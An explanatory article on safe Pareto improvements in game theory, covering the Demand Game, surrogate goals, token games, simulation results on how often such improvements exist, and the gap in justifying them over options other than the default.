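# Why a better option is not always the one to choose: safe Pareto improvements and the justification gap

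## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and what does it guarantee?

In game theory, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how several parties bargain, or have others bargain for them, that leaves every party at least as well off as without the change, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The term builds on the older economic concept of a Pareto improvement, an outcome that makes at least one party better off than another outcome would and nobody worse off. An SPI is "safe" because the parties don't need to know, agree on or even guess what would have happened by default, meaning without any SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, presented at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2021, and published a longer journal version in 2022.

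An SPI is thus at least as good as the default for everyone. It is harder to say whether that is reason enough to choose it when the parties have many other options.

### Chicken, and the trouble with several equilibria

An agent's *option set* is everything the agent could choose. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities across the possible states of the world, weighted by the agent's probabilities for those states: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*), where *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the agent finds the result of choosing *a* in state *s*. If utility equals money, a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 3, which is less than that of a guaranteed 4. According to the standard theory of rational choice, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility in the whole set.

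In a game, the states include what other people will do, and those people are making the same calculation. Chicken is the classic illustration of the trouble this causes. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. The first number in each cell is the first driver's utility, and the second number is the second driver's.

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
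|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first driver thinks that the second will dare with probability *q*. Her expected utility is then −5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 7*q* if she dares and 1 − *q* if she swerves, so she should dare if *q* is below 1/6 and swerve if it is above. To predict *q*, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each dares with probability 1/6, which gives each an expected utility of 5/6 and a 1 in 36 chance of a crash. Game theorists have no agreed method for choosing among the three.

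This makes it hard even to compare games. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides whether two people play Chicken or receive \$5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would choose among Chicken's equilibria.

It also makes agreements hard to reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so everyone can see that the default is mutual defection and that a binding contract to cooperate is good for both. Now suppose the two drivers consider a contract to toss a coin over who dares and who swerves. The contract is worth 1 to each in expectation, which is more than the 5/6 each expects in the third equilibrium. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 2 without the contract and will refuse to sign, and both drivers may be this confident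 at once. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the drivers what they expect may not help, since each has a motive to claim to be confident whether or not she is.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for improvements that hold despite such disagreement. In their model, each player delegates the game to a *representative*, a person or program whose strategic judgment she trusts more than her own. By default, each player tells her representative, "play this game as well as you can". The players do not know how the representatives will then play, and may be unable or unwilling to assign probabilities to it. They can instead tell their representatives to choose only from certain actions and to value the outcomes in a certain way, which may differ from how the players themselves value them.

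The example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to handle the matter. A country can demand the desert with its military (DM), refrain from demanding it but raise a military for defence (RM), demand it by sending only its leader (DL), or neither demand nor arm (RL). The conference paper gives these payoffs, with Aliceland's actions in the rows:

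| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, makes a demand (DM)** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, makes no demand (RM)** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, makes a demand (DL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, makes no demand (RL)** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

One action *strictly dominates* another if it yields more whatever the opponent does. RM strictly dominates both unarmed actions here, so a sensible commission will never choose DL or RL. (DM also yields more than DL and RL, except against an opposing DM, where all three yield −5. A longer draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer from December 2021 gives the war payoffs as −3, −3, which removes the tie.) Removing DL and RL leaves the top left corner of the table, which is Chicken with the same numbers as above, so war is possible, though nobody can say how likely it is.

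The improvement is for both parliaments to tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands, (DL, DL), as though it were worth −5 to each side. In truth it is worth 1 to each, because two leaders who both claim a desert do no great harm. The default can go by the name of *plain delegation*, and the altered instruction by the name of *softened delegation*. Under softened delegation the commissions face this game:

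| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

It is Chicken again, to the last digit, with leaders in place of armies.

The false valuation of (DL, DL) is needed because disarmament alone could leave one side worse off than plain delegation. If the commissions chose between DL and RL by the true payoffs, DL would strictly dominate RL (1 against 0, and 2 against 1), so both sides would send their leaders and each would get 1. That is better than war, but Aliceland might have obtained 2 under plain delegation if Bobbesia had backed down, in which case disarmament would give it 1 less. The false valuation keeps the commissions as cautious or as bold as they would have been with armies.

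Each instruction must also depend on the other. A country that unconditionally bound itself to send no army would get −5 against an armed opponent, and the opponent would get 5. So each parliament instructs its commission to play the softened game if the other parliament has given the same instruction, and to play DM otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for any SPI there are such paired instructions from which neither side gains by deviating, provided that the default gives each player at least what she could secure against the most hostile opponent.

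### The two assumptions, and why beliefs drop out

The argument that softened delegation is an SPI needs two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action from the game does not change how they play the rest. The second is that they play *isomorphic* games in corresponding ways. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling a player's utilities can turn one into the other. So if the representatives would have chosen (DM, RM) in one game, they choose the matching pair (DL, RL) in the other.

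In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate both assumptions by imagining that each representative owns a book. Each page describes a game without dominated actions and recommends an action, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. Given a new game, the representative strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page whose game has the same structure, and takes the action recommended there. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, whatever their books recommend. The armed and unarmed versions of Chicken share a page, so a parliament can know that its commission will make the same choice in both without knowing what the book recommends.

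So the outcomes pair off, and one can compare them row by row using the true payoffs:

| Under plain delegation | True payoffs | Under softened delegation | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −5, −5 | (DL, DL) | 1, 1 |
| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes, where each country's payoff is 6 higher. If a parliament believes that plain delegation would lead to war with probability *w*, its expected gain from softened delegation is 6*w*, which cannot be negative. The two parliaments may hold quite different values of *w*, but neither expects to lose from the switch. A parliament that is certain there will be no war expects no gain or loss. If the commissions would play the third equilibrium of Chicken, for instance, *w* is 1/36, and each country's expected utility rises from 5/6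 to 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game Γ, and treat it as a random variable. A second game, Γˢ, is made from Γ by restricting the actions and possibly altering the utilities. They call Γˢ an SPI on Γ if **u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty, where **u** lists the original players' true utilities and the inequality holds for each player. The SPI is *strict* if some player also gains with positive probability, as happens in the Demand Game whenever war has a positive probability. They also prove that Γˢ is an SPI exactly when there is an *outcome correspondence*, like the one in the table above, that links each outcome of Γ to those that might replace it, and every replacement is at least as good for every player as the original outcome.

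"With certainty" means certainty given the two assumptions, and both are open to challenge. Striking out dominated actions is standard in game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that it becomes implausible if the representatives can make commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The better-known objection is to the assumption about isomorphic games. Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, so the names of the actions can matter even where the payoffs do not. For example, a commission might find it easier to send a leader than an army. Suppose that Bobbesia would have backed down before an army, but Aliceland backs down when only leaders can be sent. Aliceland's payoff then falls from 2 to 0, so the improvement was not safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that such context belongs in the description of the game, and they confine their results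 to games in which it plays no role. This is reasonable in theory, but anyone who designs a real SPI still has to make the substitute game feel like the original.

### The general definition

Nothing in the basic idea requires representatives with altered utilities. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé work with *program games*, in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting, and they define an SPI as a transformation. Let *p* = (*p*₁, *p*₂) be a profile, which says what each player would submit by default, and let *P* be the space of all such profiles under consideration. An SPI is a function *f*, with *f*(*p*) = (*f*₁(*p*₁), *f*₂(*p*₂)), such that

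*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every player *i* and every profile *p* in *P*.

In the Demand Game, *p*₁ would be Alice's way of playing with armies, whatever it is, and *f*₁ would apply the same way of playing to the game without armies. The definition also covers other devices, such as renegotiation, in which two programs replace a wasteful outcome with a better one if both agree.

The force of the definition lies in the words "every profile". Take any probability distribution μ over *P*. Since the inequality holds for each *p*, it holds for the weighted average as well:

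Σ μ(*p*) · *u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ Σ μ(*p*) · *u*ᵢ(*p*).

An expected utility maximizer choosing between the default and *f* applied to that default therefore never has reason to prefer the default, whatever she believes about *p*. A player who assigns no probabilities can reach the same conclusion. In the December 2021 draft, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a player who has several models of how the representatives might work and no idea how likely each is. They write that the only widely accepted reason she can still have for preferring one instruction to another is that it does at least as well under every model and better under some.

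The inequality uses the same distribution μ on both sides. If adopting *f* led the players to choose a different *p*, say a more aggressive one because aggression would now do them less harm, the sum on the left would need a different distribution and the inequality would no longer follow. The inequality also compares *f* only with the default, not with the other options.

### Surrogate goals

The idea predates the formal model and began with work on threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 while at CLR. Tobias Baumann wrote the first blog post about it in 2017 and coined the name "surrogate goals".

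Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent who wants money but cares more about staying alive. An extortionist may threaten to kill her unless she pays. To guard against this, she adds to her utility function *U* a second component *V*, a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If the change is credible, an extortionist will now threaten to build the sphere instead. She may still pay, as she might have before, but if the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere gets built and she stays alive. Baumann thought this would be hard for humans, who cannot easily change what they care about, and more realistic for advanced AI systems.

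Like the unarmed clash in the Demand Game, the sphere is a harmless event that somebody has agreed to treat as a disaster. Baumann's conditions for success also resemble the second assumption. The surrogate goal should be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it is neither more nor less attractive to threaten than the original goal. If spheres are cheaper to make than murders are to commit, the agent will attract more threats. If they are more expensive, the extortionist has a reason to ignore the sphere or to punish her for adopting the surrogate goal. Baumann admits that neutrality is difficult to arrange, since the price of platinum can change.

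Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, raised a different objection. Once the agent truly dreads the sphere, she has the same motive to avoid threats involving it as she had to avoid the original threats, so she may add another surrogate goal or delete the first. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping the new goal, for instance by caring about keeping it for its own sake, but concedes that it is unclear how to implement such a commitment.

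A surrogate goal differs from softened delegation in that only the threatened party has to act. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of SPI *unilateral*. In their simplest example, one player gives in to a temptation, the other responds with tight control, and the payoffs are 1 and 2. If the first player binds her representative not to give in, the second no longer has a reason to use control, and both get 4.

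### Token games

Softened delegation depends on a representative who follows an instruction to treat a harmless outcome as a catastrophe. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe a method that doesn't need such a representative. The players first play a *token game*, in which each privately writes a word on a slip of paper, such as "token dare" or "token swerve", and they reveal the slips together. The words mean nothing by themselves, but the players have committed beforehand to carry out a particular combination of actions in the real game for each pair of words, and this gives each pair a payoff. The token game is an SPI, by the same reasoning as before, if it is isomorphic to the original game without its dominated actions and each of its outcomes is better than the matching original one.

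Without false valuations, the token game's true payoffs must themselves keep the structure of the original. Each player's new utility has to be a rescaling of the old one, *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ with *m*ᵢ greater than zero. Chicken on its own can't be improved this way. From the outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2), one driver can gain only at the other's expense, so the rescaling must leave both 2 and 0 unchanged. A rescaling of this form that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so the crash stays at −5.

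The players can do better if they can also promise each other payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a version of Chicken in which each player gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 5. They then add an action for the second player, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving strictly dominates it, so the second player would not concede by default. But the players can agree that if the slips read "token dare" and "token swerve", the second will concede and the first will hand over 3 of her 8, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar promises for the other slips turn every old payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so even the crash improves from −9 to −2. If no action like Concede is available, the players can sell an outsider a security that pays out only after a wasteful token outcome, and share the price. The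 buyer needs probabilities to value the security, but the players don't need any.

### How often do such improvements exist?

The Demand Game happens to include harmless actions that nobody would take by default. To see how much SPIs depend on such actions being available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, 350,000 in all, drawing every payoff independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They repeatedly removed strictly dominated actions until none remained, then checked whether an SPI existed under various powers of commitment. In the table below, "simple agreement" means a contract on a single combination of strategies that is at least as good for everyone as every remaining outcome. "Money burning" means that players can also promise to destroy some of their own utility, which sometimes helps them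 give the token game the required structure.

| Power of commitment | Games with an SPI | Games in which only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered utilities for representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| Simple agreement | 7.5% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

The first row is the method used in the Demand Game, which works in about one random game in sixteen. Payments make a large difference, but less than the 46.3% suggests, because in 71% of the games where they produce an SPI, only one of the two players can gain and the other is no worse off. Both can gain in about 13% of all games. The figures also depend on how readily the players dismiss actions as irrational. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that a random mixture of other actions dominates, the number of games with an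 SPI rose under every power of commitment, by 11% for token games with payments and by 54% for token games with money burning. Drawing payoffs from a normal distribution gave similar results.

Independent random payoffs make a neutral but unrealistic test. Payoffs in real disputes have structure, because the parties' interests conflict over some outcomes and coincide over others. People can also sometimes invent a harmless substitute for a fight. The percentages are therefore better evidence about how the methods compare than about how many actual conflicts would admit an SPI.

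Where several SPIs exist, the players must still agree on one, which can itself be a bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often players favour different SPIs, valuing each SPI by a player's average gain over the outcomes still possible. With altered utilities, the two players had the same favourite in 6.2% of all games and different favourites in only 0.2%. For token games with payments, the figures were 4.9% and 8.4%, since payments also let the players shift gains from one to the other.

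## Why does beating the default not settle the choice?

Players who disagree about which SPI to adopt can still agree that each one is at least as good for everyone as the default. That agreement doesn't establish that they should adopt an SPI at all, and the reason is unrelated to bargaining. Suppose a commuter takes the bus to work by default, and the bus company starts serving free coffee. She likes coffee, so she knows without a traffic forecast that the bus with coffee is better for her than the bus without it. But she could also take the train, and she still doesn't know whether the bus with coffee is better than that.

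### Ruled out, permitted and required

Let *A* be the default, *B* the SPI and *C* some other option. If EU(*B*) > EU(*A*), an agent who maximizes expected utility should not choose *A*. This does not show that the agent should choose *B*, because *C* may have higher expected utility than *B*.

Three verdicts on an option are easy to run together here:

- An option is *ruled out* if at least one option in the set has a higher expected utility.
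- An option is *permitted* if no option in the set has a higher expected utility.
- An option is *required* if every other option in the set has a lower expected utility.

One comparison can be enough to rule an option out, because an option is ruled out if any other available option is better. Showing that an option is permitted means comparing it with every alternative, and an option is required only if it is better than all of them. The theorem that softened delegation is an SPI compares only *B* with *A*. It can therefore rule out *A*, but it cannot show that *B* is permitted, let alone required, unless *A* and *B* are the agent's only options. In that case, whatever rules out *A* also makes *B* required.

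Even to rule out *A*, the agent must give a crash some chance, however small, because otherwise she expects the same from both.

### Three options in Chicken

Alice and Bob play Chicken through representatives, with the same payoffs as before. Plain delegation is again the default. Under softened delegation, Alice and Bob arrange to lose 1 each in a crash instead of 5, while their representatives go on playing as though they would lose 5. The softened crash is still bad for both, unlike the substitute for war in the Demand Game. Alice's remaining option is a commitment to Dare, in which she binds her representative to dare and lets Bob's side know.

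Alice has the following beliefs about how delegated play would end:

| Delegated play ends with | Probability | Alice's payoff, plain delegation | Alice's payoff, softened delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both daring | 0.2 | −5 | −1 |
| Only Alice's side daring | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Bob's side daring | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swerving | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected utility** | | **−0.2** | **0.6** |

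The difference of 0.8 comes entirely from the crash, which has a probability of 0.2 and a payoff that is 4 higher after softening. So, as in the Demand Game, softened delegation beats plain delegation under every belief on which a crash has some chance.

The value of the commitment to Dare depends on the probability *q* that Bob's representative swerves once he knows that Alice's will dare:

2*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 5.

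This *q* is separate from the probability that Bob swerves under plain delegation, which Alice estimates at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If *q* were also 0.5, the commitment would be worth −1.5, much less than either kind of delegation. The commitment is attractive only if it changes what Bob's side does.

| *q* | Value of the commitment | Alice's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 | Softened delegation, plain delegation, commitment |
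| 0.75 | 0.25 | Softened delegation, commitment, plain delegation |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | Commitment, softened delegation, plain delegation |

The commitment is better than plain delegation when *q* is above about 0.69, and better than softened delegation when *q* is above 0.8. If these three are Alice's only options, she must choose softened delegation when *q* is below 0.8 and the commitment when *q* is above it. When *q* is exactly 0.8, she may choose either. Plain delegation is ruled out at every value of *q*, but that never helps Alice decide between the other two.

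Alice could reasonably think that *q* is high. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play a strictly dominated action. If Alice's representative can only dare, Bob gets −5 if his representative dares and 0 if it swerves. Daring is then strictly dominated, so Bob's representative will swerve. Under this assumption, *q* is 1, provided that Bob delegates plainly and his representative learns of the commitment in time.

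In practice, neither condition is certain to hold. In its April 2026 research agenda on SPIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may bind their successors before either learns of the other's commitment. Alice has to consider that Bob may be making the same commitment at the same time, which is the main reason *q* might be well below 1.

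### Every belief, but only one comparison

An argument that holds under every belief is stronger than one that depends on an estimate such as *q* for comparing softened with plain delegation. But that argument does not extend to the commitment, as the next table shows. The table lists Alice's payoff from each option, depending on how delegated play would end and how Bob's representative would respond to a commitment.

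| Delegated play would end with | Plain delegation | Softened delegation | Commitment, if Bob's side would swerve | Commitment, if Bob's side would dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both daring | −5 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| Only Alice's side daring | 2 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Only Bob's side daring | 0 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| Both swerving | 1 | 1 | 2 | −5 |

Alice can again compare the two kinds of delegation row by row, without knowing which row she is in. But to compare softened delegation with the commitment, she needs some view about Bob's response, because softened delegation always does better if Bob's side would dare and never does better if it would swerve.

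How high *q* must be for the commitment to be better depends on what she expects from delegated play. If *S* is the value of softened delegation to her, *q* must be greater than (5 + *S*)/7. *S* ranges from −1, if she is certain of a crash, to 2, if she is certain to win, so the threshold ranges from 4/7 (about 0.57) to 1. If *q* is below 4/7, she should prefer softened delegation to the commitment whatever she believes about delegated play. That result is also robust, but it depends on a belief about *q*, which does not follow from the SPI theorem.

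"Better under every belief" is easy to confuse with "better than every option". The SPI theorem shows that *B* is better than the default whatever the agent believes about the default, but a proof that *B* is permitted has to compare *B* with every option, given the agent's actual beliefs. Because the theorem compares *B* only with the default, it does not show whether *B* is better than *C*.

### Oesterheld's gap, restated

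Oesterheld, who had proposed surrogate goals, raised this problem in a post called *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An SPI may make everyone better off than they would be under particular default strategies. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, he asks why the agents should then use the improved versions of those strategies instead of something that is neither a default strategy nor an improved version of one.

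In an appendix to its agenda, the Center restates the question in the earlier notation, where *P* is the space of default profiles and *f* is the transformation that improves them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, *P* includes every way the representatives might play the game that satisfies the assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games. But in every profile in *P*, they play the true game, with all its actions and its true payoffs. The definition compares *f*(*p*) only with *p*, for each *p* in *P*, so it does not guarantee that everyone is better off under *f*(*p*) than under some profile *p*′ outside *P*.

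Alice's commitment to Dare is such a *p*′. A representative who may only dare is playing a different game from the true game of Chicken, in which he could also swerve. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that softened delegation is an improvement however the representatives play. Their proof therefore covers every temperament and every theory of equilibrium selection the representatives might have, but not the other instructions Alice might give them.

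Even within *P*, the guarantee compares each profile only with its own improved version. A plain win is worth 2 to Alice and a softened crash −1, so one default profile can be better for her than the improved version of another. This matters little unless she has some control over how the representatives play, for example by choosing her representative or writing his program.

Changing the device does not necessarily close the justification gap. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld start from the same *P* as Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, so they too are improvements on delegated play of the true game. The Center suggests closing the gap by finding an *f* that is an SPI on any space of programs, which it takes to be the aim of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. It compares this with what Oesterheld calls "decision factorization", splitting the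 decision into stages. If such an *f* exists, the commitment to Dare also has a safer version, and the agent need not treat one default as special. But an *f* that improves every option does not determine which improved option is best.

The Center also separates Oesterheld's question from one about incentives. Suppose that *f* improves on every original strategy, so that no default is special. Alice may still hesitate to agree to it because she fears that Bob will then bargain harder. That worry would remain even if someone had solved Oesterheld's problem.

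### Would anyone consider the commitment?

People usually compare a proposal with what they would otherwise do, and one might object that no sensible person in Alice's position would consider binding herself to dare. This objection is strongest if it means that Alice cannot make this commitment, because an option she cannot take gives her no reason to reject the SPI.

But softened delegation also needs binding instructions. In the Demand Game, each parliament orders its commission to demand the desert with an army unless the other side has agreed to soften. A parliament that can issue that order can usually issue it without the condition too. The SPI can still be available without the commitment, for example if a court will enforce a contract that both players have signed but not a threat that one of them has made. Anyone who relies on this exception has to check case by case what the court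 will enforce.

The reply may mean only that nobody would think of the commitment. That might explain why people choose an SPI, but it doesn't show that they are right to. If Alice has time to examine only two options, she can reasonably take the better of them. But she loses that reason once somebody mentions another option, and an adviser who already knows of one can't use her ignorance to justify the choice. The commitment is also familiar from advice to players of Chicken, who are told to throw the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

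The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives. It expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs anyway, so the plan is not evidence that hard commitments will be common. But the Center also describes how a party could make a hard commitment after carefully considering a gentler one. The party might first consider a commitment that it would revoke if it discovered that the other side had made an incompatible one. It might then reason that the other side, knowing this, would demand more to make it back down, and conclude that an unconditional commitment is safer.

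The reply may also mean that the commitment is a bad idea, and it may well be. If Alice thinks that *q* is 0.6, the commitment is worth −0.8 to her, and she should choose softened delegation from the three options. But this argument relies on her beliefs about Bob, and SPIs were supposed to make such arguments unnecessary. It is only as sound as the estimate of *q*, and a player who thought that *q* was 0.9 would have no reason to accept it.

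Peaceful options can also be better than the SPI. Suppose Alice and Bob could sign a binding contract to swerve, which would give each of them 1. If Bob shares Alice's beliefs about delegated play, he too expects 0.6 from softened delegation, since the game and the probabilities are symmetric. Both would then prefer the contract to the SPI, and nobody could object that it was reckless or unfair. The contract is not an SPI, because a player who would have won by default gets 1 instead of 2. But an expected utility maximizer has no reason to insist on this kind of safety when she expects a less safe option to give her more on average. So even if everyone agreed to rule out threats, they would still need to compare the SPI with the peaceful options.

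### What robustness to all beliefs achieves

The SPI can help when both players are too confident to accept this contract. Suppose each player is now 90% confident of winning under delegation and gives the remaining 10% to a crash, though they cannot both be right. Each expects 1.3 from plain delegation, 1.7 from softened delegation and 1 from the contract. Both will refuse the contract, but if the choice is between the two kinds of delegation, both will accept softening.

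According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a related advantage of SPIs is that they leave the division between the parties to whatever bargaining would have taken place anyway. Classic solutions to bargaining problems, such as those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, require the parties to accept a particular notion of a fair division. With surrogate goals and similar devices, each party also makes the same demands as under its original strategy. An attempt to reduce conflict can backfire if it raises the parties' demands, which makes a clash more likely, or lowers one party's demands, which makes that party easier to exploit. SPIs that leave demands unchanged avoid both dangers, provided the parties don't bargain differently because they expect an SPI to be available, a possibility the Center sets aside at this point.

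These are good reasons for an organisation that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict to promote SPIs, but not necessarily for Alice, who wants to do well herself. At *q* = 0.9, the commitment to Dare is worth 1.3 to her and −0.5 to Bob, for a total of 0.8. Softened delegation is worth 0.6 to each, or 1.2 in total, if Alice's probabilities are used for both. An outsider who gives the players equal weight would therefore choose softened delegation, while Alice would choose the commitment. The outsider's choice also depends on *q*, because the total value of the commitment is 12*q* − 10, which exceeds 1.2 once *q* is above about 0.93, compared with a threshold of 0.8 for Alice alone.

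Robustness does let someone shorten a long list of options. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, a principal chooses from a given set which game a group of agents will play. She may aim to help one player, serve the players' social preferences or pursue her own. If she can show that one game is a strict safe improvement on another by her standard, she can rule out the worse one without working out which equilibrium the agents would reach in either. This settles her choice if only one game remains, but if several remain, as softened delegation and the commitment to Dare do for Alice, she needs another basis for choosing.

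How the default compares with the other options also matters. An SPI is at least as good as the default, so if the default is at least as good as every other option, the SPI must be too. Alice can therefore be sure that softened delegation is permitted if plain delegation was the best option she had before softening was proposed. But with *q* at 0.9, plain delegation was worth −0.2 and the commitment to Dare was worth 1.3, so the SPI was an improvement on a poor choice.

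## When does maximizing expected utility select the improvement?

An agent who maximizes expected utility sometimes chooses an SPI without relying on any special principle. This can happen because she believes the default was already the best of her original options, or because the improvement works on every option she has.

### Trusting the representative

The most natural reason to think well of the default is that the representative is the better judge, which is also why players delegate in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model. A parliament that doesn't know what its commission will demand may still expect a better result from the commission than from any explicit order. This belief is a comparison and doesn't require probabilities about play. Someone who lets a grandmaster take over her chess game can be confident that his move will be at least as good as any she could name, without knowing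 which move he will make or how likely he is to win.

The reasoning can be made exact. Suppose that the representative learns some fact *X* about the situation and then takes the action with the highest expected utility given *X*. Let *a* be any action that Alice could order him to take instead. Since he could have chosen *a* himself, whatever *X* turns out to be,

E[*u*(his choice) | *X*] ≥ E[*u*(*a*) | *X*].

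Averaging both sides over the possible values of *X* gives EU(delegating) ≥ EU(ordering *a*). This holds for every *a*, so plain delegation is at least as good as any order. Softened delegation is at least as good as plain delegation, so Alice can choose it without estimating how the game will go.

Alice needs a representative who wants what she wants, knows at least as much as she does and uses that knowledge well. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting incentives. The inequality also requires Bob's side to behave the same way whether Alice delegates or gives an order, which is harder to meet. In their model each side can see the other's instructions, so an order to dare might make Bob's representative swerve. A representative's skill at playing Chicken is no evidence about the value of such an order, because a commitment to dare that Bob can see may be worth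 more to Alice than the best player in the world.

Alice could try to extend her trust in her representative by letting him decide about commitments as well. If he is the better judge of when to bind himself, then the instruction "do whatever is best, including committing to dare" is at least as good as any commitment she could choose for him. But Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives cannot make further commitments. Alice's trust gives her a reason to reject a commitment only if her representative can make commitments himself, and in that case the proof that softened delegation is an SPI no longer applies.

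### What Alice would have to believe

Alice's probabilities in the Chicken example show that an SPI can be the best option even when the default is poor. She expects −0.2 from plain delegation and thinks Bob's side will swerve half the time. If she could secretly order her representative to swerve, leaving Bob's side to play as before, she would expect 0.5. So by her own estimates, she shouldn't trust her representative with the original game.

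He dares too often. Alice gives a crash a probability of 0.2 and a win 0.3, so when he dares, Bob's side also dares 40% of the time. Daring is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 to her, while swerving would be worth 0.6. Under softening, a crash is worth −1 instead of −5, so daring in the same cases is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and he is right to dare. He is also right to swerve when he does, because Bob's side then dares 60% of the time, which makes swerving worth 0.4 and daring 0.2. Overall, a secret order to dare and a secret order to swerve are each worth 0.5 under softening, while leaving the choice to him is worth 0.6. He has some insight into what Bob's side will do, but Alice benefits from leaving the choice to him only when a crash is less harmful.

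Alice has alternatives to softened delegation other than giving orders. Softened delegation is the best option in the following table only if she holds all the beliefs in the last column.

| Rival option | Value to Alice | What she must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Secret order to swerve | The probability that Bob's side swerves | This probability is at most 0.6 |
| Public commitment to swerve | The probability that Bob's side swerves on learning of it | This probability is at most 0.6 |
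| Public commitment to Dare | 7*q* − 5 | *q* is at most 0.8 |
| Contract for both to swerve | 1 | Bob would not sign, or nobody would enforce it |
| Deeper softening, with a crash that costs nothing | 0.8 | It is not available |

These beliefs are plausible. Bob's side will probably dare if it knows that Alice's side will swerve, and Alice may well doubt that a commitment to Dare would reach Bob in time. But none of these beliefs follows from the theorem about SPIs.

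### Improvements for players without probabilities

Asking Alice for all these estimates fits poorly with the purpose of SPIs. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, SPIs were originally meant for players who lack probabilistic beliefs about how their delegates will play. The reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain, is that players who could calculate what they expect from the default could instead bind their representatives to a joint lottery over efficient outcomes that gives both players a higher expected utility. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Alice and Bob would each expect 1 from a coin toss over who dares, compared with 0.6 from softened delegation if Bob shares Alice's beliefs.

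A player with no probabilities has no expected utilities to maximize, and a player with probabilities may find something better than the SPI. How serious this is depends on how much waste the SPI leaves. Softened delegation leaves some in Chicken, because each driver still loses 1 in a crash. It leaves none in the Demand Game, where no outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total and all four outcomes under softened delegation give them exactly 2. If the parliaments agree about the probabilities, a lottery that gives Aliceland more than softened delegation must give Bobbesia less, so they can't find a contract that both prefer.

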